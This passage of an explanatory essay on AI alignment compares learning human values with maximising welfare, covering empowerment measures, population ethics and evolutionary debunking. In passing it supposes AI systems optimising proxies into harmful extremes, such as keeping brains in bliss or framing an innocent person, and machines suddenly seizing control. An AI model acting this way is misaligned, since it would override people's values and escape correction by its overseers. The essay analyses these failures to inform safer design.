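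Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the best evidence against this explanation. Sixteen of their 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with OpenAI's models, which should look less like tests. The trained model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to ordinary use, but the smaller gain there may mean that part of the improvement was specific to artificial tests, or that the real conversations left less room to improve.

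### Whose reasons the model extends

In all these experiments, the developer chose the values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave, and Anthropic wrote the constitution that Kutasov and colleagues used. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that their choice of traits doesn't settle which values AI should have, and that society needs to discuss that question.

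The cheese experiment shows how this training differs from value learning. The conversations supported affordability and pro-American values equally well, and each model adopted whichever explanation its documents contained. Li and colleagues wanted this control. But if the conversations had come from real people who just liked mild cheese, both models would have been wrong about them, and nothing in the training would have revealed the error.

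A document can therefore give a model a normative assumption but can't show that the assumption is true. If a developer wrongly believed that people who take slow trains are mostly saving money, midtraining could lead the model to apply that mistake to every traveller's holidays. Using a larger set of consistent documents would only make the model extend the mistake more reliably.

The methods could still help value learning if the document is about how to treat evidence of what people want. It might explain why an assistant should ask when two readings of someone's choices lead to different actions, or why a person's late-night choices deserve less weight if the person regularly regrets them. Ana's assistant would then get its general approach from the developer and learn what Ana values from Ana herself. Researchers could test this by training a model on such a document and repeating an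 experiment like the one with the patient's doctors, to see whether the model now asks if family medicine matters to the patient.

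## Learning welfare instead of human values

Ana's assistant has had to learn what she thinks about trains, late television, her brother, automated greetings and semi-sentient bears, and each subject has brought new difficulties. Its designers could instead give it the simpler goal of making her life go as well as possible for her, whatever she chooses or says. A more powerful system could try to maximise everyone's total welfare.

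### Why aim at welfare?

The goal of welfare can be stated in one sentence, unlike a list of what people value. Arbital's *Complexity of value* quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and many more. If only welfare matters in the end, a machine needs just one intrinsic value and can work out the rest from cause and effect. It could infer that a scorpion in the bedroom is bad for Ana because scorpion stings hurt, even if nobody had ever expressed a view about scorpions.

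A welfare goal might also avoid some mistakes that come from learning preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that people's choices can be malicious or based on false information. Preferences can also be adaptive, meaning that people who live with poverty or discrimination lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. The economist Amartya Sen made this point, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites it as one reason satisfying preferences is an unreliable stand-in for welfare.

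Suppose Rosa has cleaned houses since she was twelve, and everyone around her has told her that studying isn't for people like her. She turns down a free evening course. An assistant that learns from her choices will conclude that she doesn't want an education, and may then never mention a course or a better job to her. More years of her choices would only confirm the conclusion. An assistant that aimed to improve her welfare would have to estimate what the course would do for her life.

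This advantage depends on how the assistant measures welfare. If it asks Rosa how satisfied she is with her life, she may say 7 out of 10, because she has adapted her expectations along with her choices.

Engineers use "utility" for the quantity a system maximises, while utilitarians use it for welfare. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) warns against confusing the two meanings. The shared word can make it sound as though machines already maximise welfare. Suppose Ana makes a yearly gift to protect tigers. A utility function in the engineers' sense can give the gift a high number because she chooses it, even if it does nothing for her own welfare. An assistant that aimed only at her welfare might cancel it. A system that aimed at the welfare of all sentient beings would count each tiger's welfare, but would not value the survival of the species for its own sake.

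Aiming at welfare therefore excludes from the start some of what people value. Supporters of this approach need to argue that those other values don't matter in themselves, not just that welfare would be easier to learn.

### Pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and the main accounts would give a machine very different problems.

If welfare is pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham thought, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. This would simplify the case of the late episode, because the assistant would not have to decide whether Ana judges better at eleven at night or the next morning. Suppose her enjoyment averages 3 for 40 minutes, and her tiredness the next day averages −0.5 for ten hours. The total is 3 × 40 − 0.5 × 600 = −180, so the assistant should not play the episode.

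But this sum works only if Ana's ratings are proportional to the intensity of her experiences. If her scale compresses strong feelings, so that a 3 stands for an intensity of 9, the total becomes 360 − 300 = 60 and she should watch. Her ratings can therefore rank her experiences correctly and still give the wrong total. Comparing Ana with Miriam is harder, because nobody can have both women's experiences and check whether a 3 stands for the same intensity in each.

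If welfare is getting what one wants, the assistant can use people's choices and statements as evidence. But it has to decide which wants count, so it needs the same tests for genuine desires as before. It also has to decide whether a satisfied desire can improve someone's life without affecting them. Suppose the tigers recover after Ana has moved abroad and stopped following the news. She got what she wanted, but it is not obvious that her life went better. If the assistant counts such desires, her welfare includes almost everything she values.

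The third account is a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, friendship, knowledge and control over one's own life. It explains most directly why Rosa's choice may be bad for her. But somebody has to write the list, decide how much friendship is worth a year of health, and say what makes a friendship good. These definitions and weights reintroduce the complexity of human values. Whoever writes the list can also disagree with Rosa about her own life, and she may be right.

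Ashton Anderson and colleagues avoid choosing between these accounts in *Position*, a 2026 paper arguing that companies should offer a version of their language models optimised for users' long-term well-being. They define well-being by how far a conversation supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. A woman in labour can be in great pain and very happy, so momentary feelings are a poor guide to well-being. They propose measuring things like regret, progress towards goals and the quality of relationships, which in practice amounts to a short list of goods.

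These outcomes arrive late and have many causes. Ana's life may be better a year after she took a new job, but perhaps only one of her several hundred conversations with the assistant influenced that decision, and the assistant can't easily tell which. Training would then tend to follow whatever signal is plentiful, such as how much she liked each answer. The proposal also lets users choose whether the model carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and lets them overrule it. This protects Ana if the assistant is wrong about what is good for her, but it makes her preferences the final authority again.

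### Welfare scores learned from examples

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to learn welfare from text. Workers wrote about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios and ranked the two scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. In one pair, the narrator goes on a first date, and her mother insists on getting text messages in one scenario and on coming along in the other. Models learned to score each scenario with the same formula that developers use for reward models. The best model ordered 81.9 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly, and 67.4 per cent of a harder set from which the researchers had filtered out misleading cues.

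They also examined one model's scores for individual sentences:

| Scenario | Score |
| --- | --- |
| I won $100,000 | 15.2 |
| I won $101,000 | 14.9 |
| I won $101,101 | 11.5 |
| My cup is half full | 0.2 |
| My cup is half empty | −1.7 |

The model also ranked the death of everyone on Earth above the narrator having a severe car accident. These were small models, and a current one would be very unlikely to make the mistake about money. But a better model trained on the same labels would still have no examples of how to add up the welfare of different people, because workers judged how pleasant each scenario would be for one typical American.

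Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, tried the same with silent video clips about 14 seconds long. Nine workers judged which of two clips was more pleasant, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed. Their best model ordered 86.7 per cent of these pairs correctly, but it got the whole order right in only 44.6 per cent of lists of three or four clips, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Even for such short clips, pleasantness depended on a mixture of feelings. The amount of joy a clip evoked predicted the ranking 51 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, while the amounts of all 27 recorded emotions predicted it 89.6 per cent of the time.

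Later research looked at people's lives as a whole instead of single moments. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models details such as income, health and employment for 64,000 people in 64 countries, and had them predict each person's life satisfaction. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points on a scale that ran up to 10. A simple linear regression had an error of 1.37, though it had the advantage of learning from answers to the same survey. The gap between the regression and the least accurate model, roughly 0.4 points, is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

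Errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whose welfare a system would most need to predict accurately. The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and most gave too much to education. They also predicted nearly the same benefit from extra income in poorer and richer countries, although the survey showed a much larger benefit in poorer ones. If Rosa lives in a poor country, such a model might recommend the evening course and underrate a pay rise.

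To test how models extend what they know, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave them invented research linking life satisfaction to fictional things, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. They then asked about five descriptions whose meanings lay between the two. Three of the four models' predictions changed smoothly from one end to the other, and the slope reversed when the researchers swapped which end was good. The researchers conclude that models extrapolate from similar wording without understanding what affects people's lives. That conclusion seems a little harsh for this experiment, since nobody could know how a fictional companion affects life satisfaction, and a prediction between two known points is a sensible guess. Extrapolating from similar wording is more worrying for real subjects, where words such as "education" and "success" often appear together without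 being equally good for people.

An observer can see people's choices but not their welfare, so each of these studies used a proxy for welfare. A system that optimised for the proxy could repeat the platforms' mistake of treating long visits as proof that people wanted to stay.

### Contentment drugs and new kinds of mind

A welfare goal seems most convenient in unfamiliar cases because it could give an answer even where people have no settled view, but that answer may not be acceptable. In an example from Arbital, a designer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a perfect simulation. The designer explains that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a real friendship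 good. Each correction adds something the designer cares about that the earlier ones did not imply.

The accounts of welfare disagree about such cases:

| Case | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | List of goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana spends her life in bed on a drug that keeps her content | Goes very well | Depends on whether her wants before or after taking the drug count | Goes badly, because she has no friends and learns nothing |
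| Engineered beings want above all to be slaves but don't enjoy it | Goes badly | Goes well | Goes badly if freedom is on the list |
| A program makes plans and pursues goals but feels nothing | Has no welfare | May have welfare | May have some goods, such as knowledge |

A designer who started with "maximise welfare" would have to choose a column before the machine could act. Most people would reject at least one verdict in each of the first two columns. The list gives the most familiar answers to the first two cases, though this is partly because whoever writes it can add anything they find missing.

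The last row may already matter in practice. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) combines leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure with leading theories of wellbeing. It argues that artificial language agents (language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan) have wellbeing, and that they don't need to be conscious to have it. The paper doesn't claim to prove this, but its argument matters to anyone building a welfare maximiser, which would have to count these agents or leave them out.

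*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) studies states in language models that work like welfare, without claiming that they make a model matter morally. It cites research on a "pain direction" in the internal activity of 25 models, which responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. The paper proposes checking whether different measures of such a state agree and whether it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A model trained to have a different level of functional welfare should also still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. A state that passed these tests would be a real and stable feature of the model. The tests don't show whether anything goes well or badly for the model, which a welfare maximiser would need to know.

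A mistake in either direction could be enormous, because programs are easy to copy. If a system wrongly concluded that a small program could be happy, it might spend resources on billions of copies and very little on Ana. If it wrongly concluded that programs could not suffer, it might run billions of suffering programs.

### More people or better lives

Even a perfect measure of each person's welfare would not determine how a machine should compare populations of different sizes. Suppose a health service looks after 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 70, and can afford one of two programmes. Pain relief would raise everyone to 72. Fertility treatment would leave them at 70 and lead to 50 more births, each new person having a welfare of 60.

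| Programme | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pain relief | 1,000 people at 72 | 72,000 | 72 |
| Fertility treatment | 1,000 people at 70 and 50 at 60 | 73,000 | 69.5 |

A machine that maximises total welfare will fund fertility treatment, and one that maximises average welfare will fund pain relief. Neither rule is safe to follow everywhere. Maximising the total favours 80,000 people with lives barely worth living, at a welfare of 1, over 1,000 people at 72. Maximising the average favours adding one person in agony, at −100, over adding the 50 people at 60, because adding the one person lowers the average only to 69.8.

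Welfare scores learned from comparisons make the total even less reliable, because they have no natural zero. If the designers subtracted 65 from everyone's score, pain relief would have a total of 7,000 and fertility treatment only 5,000 − 250 = 4,750, so the ranking of the two programmes would reverse. The designers would have to decide how good a life must be for its existence to count as an improvement, and workers don't answer that question when they rank pairs of scenarios.

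Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, explains why no cleverer formula removes the difficulty. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions that most people find attractive. The conflict between them takes only a few steps:

1. Start with 1,000 people at 100. Raise them all to 101 and add 200,000 people at 1. This should not make things worse, since everyone already there gains and the new people have lives worth living.
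2. Now put all 201,000 people at 2. A large enough gain in equality should make this at least as good, and here the total and the average rise as well.
3. Raise all 201,000 people to 3. This must be better, since every single person gains.
4. The result is better than the original 1,000 people at 100. But it also seems that some population with excellent lives should be at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

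If 1,000 people at 100 is such a population, the steps contradict the last condition. (If it isn't, the same steps work with a population that is.) A machine that ranks every population from best to worst has to violate at least one of the four conditions.

Giving weight to both total and average welfare helps only over a limited range of population sizes. Suppose a designer scores a population by its total welfare plus 1,000 times its average. For 1,000 people with equal lives, the two parts count equally. If new technology lets the population grow to a million, the average contributes only a thousandth as much as the total. A weight that seemed reasonable for the population the designer had in mind therefore has little effect in a much larger one.

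Eckersley expects that learning people's values won't avoid the theorem either, because human supervisors will show the same conflict when they compare populations two at a time. Each comparison can seem right even when the answers form a circle. Eckersley suggests letting the machine treat some comparisons as uncertain. At least two steps in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would together imply an answer to it.

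The health service could then tell its staff that it cannot rank the two programmes, and leave the choice to them. This is sensible for either target, but it removes much of welfare's appeal, which was that a machine could calculate the answer in a case nobody had considered. A machine that maximises total welfare also disregards how it does so. It might, for example, frame an innocent person to prevent a riot, unless the designers add rights to the goal.

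### How exact does the goal have to be?

So far, welfare has needed several additions before it gave acceptable answers. Yudkowsky thinks this will happen to any simple goal. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he describes human motivation as "a thousand shards of desire". A mother's love for her daughter isn't a calculated way to increase something else. He suggests testing people who believe that one principle explains everything of value by asking whether they accept that a mother's love is good only when it serves that principle. Showing that the principle would lead mothers to love their daughters isn't enough. Many people who like the idea of maximising pleasure would hesitate to accept this about love.

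Arbital gives a reason why simple goals can look better in tests than they are. For a machine with little influence, the easiest way to make Ana happier may be to give her slightly more freedom. With enough power, it could produce much more happiness by keeping brains in a permanent state of bliss. As with the coin in CoinRun, a test under ordinary conditions would not reveal that the machine placed no value on freedom.

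Arbital also argues that complex values are unlikely to have a short description, because very few 1,000-byte strings can be compressed even to 990 bytes. This reasoning works for strings picked at random, but human values are not random. A few laws of physics describe an enormous range of events, and nobody could have predicted that by counting strings. The examples of love, freedom and real friendship are better evidence, because they show that the simple principles people have proposed leave things out, though they can't rule out a better simple principle.

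A separate claim is that value is fragile, so a goal that is almost right may achieve almost nothing. In Arbital's example, an AI has 950 of the 1,000 bytes that describe a worthwhile life. The missing bytes encode the requirement that someone be there to experience it, so the AI creates a world with no value. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three things whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. Without boredom, a mind might repeat its single best experience for ever. But he also says people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few qualities. This suggests that the future could be good without every detail of human values, provided it kept the most important ones.

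The disagreement depends partly on whether one value can replace another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of effort between pleasure, friendship and freedom, which are equally important. If each is essential, the value of the result might be the cube root of the product of the three amounts. If they can partly replace one another, it might be the sum of the square roots of the amounts. The table shows the share of the best possible value that the machine achieves with various goals.

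| The machine's goal | Each good is essential | Goods can partly replace one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three, with equal weights | 100% | 100% |
| All three, with weights of 40, 40 and 20 | 95% | 96% |
| Pleasure and friendship only | 0% | 82% |
| Pleasure only | 0% | 58% |

Giving goods the wrong weights does little harm, whether the goods are essential or replaceable. Leaving a good out is disastrous if it is essential, and a significant but lesser loss if other goods can make up for it. In this calculation, a complex goal that is roughly right does much better than a simple one that leaves out a single good.

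For a similar reason, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. In the usual examples, someone describes a good future and forgets something like consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A model that has learned from thousands of photographs will rarely make that mistake, and what it learns, though imperfect, is still very face-like. A machine that learned what flourishing looks like from many examples might be wrong in similarly minor ways.

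However, a machine that searched for the most face-like image possible might find a strange pattern that scores higher than any real face, like the travel plan that the reward model overrated. The calculation above assumed that the complex goal had slightly wrong weights, but a learned goal may instead have a few large errors like this. A short formula has fewer such hidden errors, and its designers can more easily foresee where it will fail, even if the failure is bad.

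Grace's other doubt is about how quickly AI would gain power. Small errors in a machine's values are most dangerous if it suddenly takes control and keeps those values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can correct the errors along the way. Companies and governments already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and public pressure limit the damage. The danger then depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the machines gain power. Grace thinks this is an empirical question that few people have studied.

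For a machine that people can correct, a learned goal that includes the important goods seems safer than a short formula that omits them. A very powerful machine that searched without limit could do great harm with either. It would need to ask about doubtful cases or hold back from extreme plans, and simplifying the goal would not give it either ability.

### Keeping people's options open

Yudkowsky mentions an old dystopia in which machines give people everything they want except control over their own lives. Some researchers propose building assistants whose goal is to give people that control. Such an assistant would try to increase what a person can do, without learning what they want to do.

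Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment. For a person in state s, it is:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing an action A, of I(A; S′ given s)

S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much a person's action reveals about S′. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. If Ana can reach four towns on a Saturday, her empowerment is 2 bits, and a rail pass that lets her reach 16 raises it to 4 bits.

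Options count only if she can control them. If there are two towns and the trains are reliable, her empowerment is 1 bit. If half the time she is sent to one of the two towns at random, regardless of her ticket, she ends up where she chose three times in four, and her empowerment falls to 0.19 bits.

An assistant with this goal does not have to interpret Rosa's refusal of the evening course, because a qualification would increase what she could do later. It also would not give Ana the drug that keeps her in bed. In new situations, it can apply the measure without predicting how a person will feel about them.

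In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues showed how to estimate a similar quantity in settings too complex for earlier methods. Their assistant did better than earlier ones on simulated tasks and worked in a cooperative cooking game. In 2025, Evan Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. The 18 participants in a test preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. The study was small, and people doing this kind of task usually want to keep control of the next decision.

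In other cases, the measure can conflict with what people want. Buying a house would use up Ana's savings and close off many other purchases, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment might always advise her to wait. It would then be treating money, like the airport queue, as an end rather than a means. Marriage, children and promises limit what people can do later, and many people value them partly for that reason.

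The formula also depends on which states count as different. Ana gets 6 bits of choice from 64 brands of jam, but only 1 bit from deciding whether to live near her brother. To make the second choice count for more, the designers would have to say which differences matter to Ana, which would mean specifying her values again.

In simulated grid worlds, Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner found in 2025 that an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Aiming to empower both people lessened the problem, but left the person the assistant was meant to help somewhat worse off. Empowerment, like welfare, therefore needs a rule for weighing different people's interests. It may be more useful as a limit on other goals, so that an assistant that has misjudged Ana still leaves her able to choose differently.

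### What if evolution shaped our values for the wrong reasons?

One argument for preferring welfare is that the details of human values are not worth copying. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments of this kind. It gives the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that they once took a pill designed to cause this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people similarly lack justification for their values, because natural selection shaped those values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

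Some versions of the argument apply only to certain values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Evolution easily explains selfishness, but equal concern for strangers is harder to explain. If they are right, a machine that learned ordinary human values would copy a bias that a machine maximising everyone's welfare would avoid.

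But evolution also explains why people like pleasure and dislike pain. Animals that enjoyed food and avoided injury were more likely to survive. A supporter of welfare can reply that people know pain is bad from feeling it, and don't need to trust an evolved belief about it. That reply has some force for pain, but much less for a list of goods that includes friendship and reputation, both of which helped people's ancestors to cooperate. The most ambitious debunking argument concludes that all our values are mistaken beyond repair, which would leave designers with no target, not even welfare. A debunking argument favours welfare only if it undermines other values without also undermining welfare.

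Dale and Saad argue that alignment has to take these arguments into account, partly because a capable machine will come across them. They do not claim that the arguments succeed. If developers train a system without these arguments and it later reads one, its values could change in a situation its training never covered. Developers probably could not remove every relevant fact from the training data, since a capable system could reconstruct the argument from what remained.

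Teaching a system to accept the good arguments is also risky. The system might learn correctly that favouring one's own species is a leftover of tribal instincts, and then reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. Ana's assistant, for example, could treat her brother as deserving no more of her time than a stranger.

Dale and Saad therefore think it is better for a machine to change its values too little than too much. Responding wrongly to one philosophical argument could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a correct response would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test such a parliament, researchers could invent evidence that people think early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident. The members,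 unaware that the case was hypothetical, would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget.

If the rules required everyone to agree, one vote against would stop the killing. But the members would need to be independent, and three copies of one model with different instructions might all make the same mistake. The parliament would also be slow to act when it should, but Dale and Saad accept this because people can usually correct a delay later. By the same reasoning, if Ana's assistant found an argument against family loyalty convincing, it should tell her about the argument and keep reminding her of her brother's birthday.
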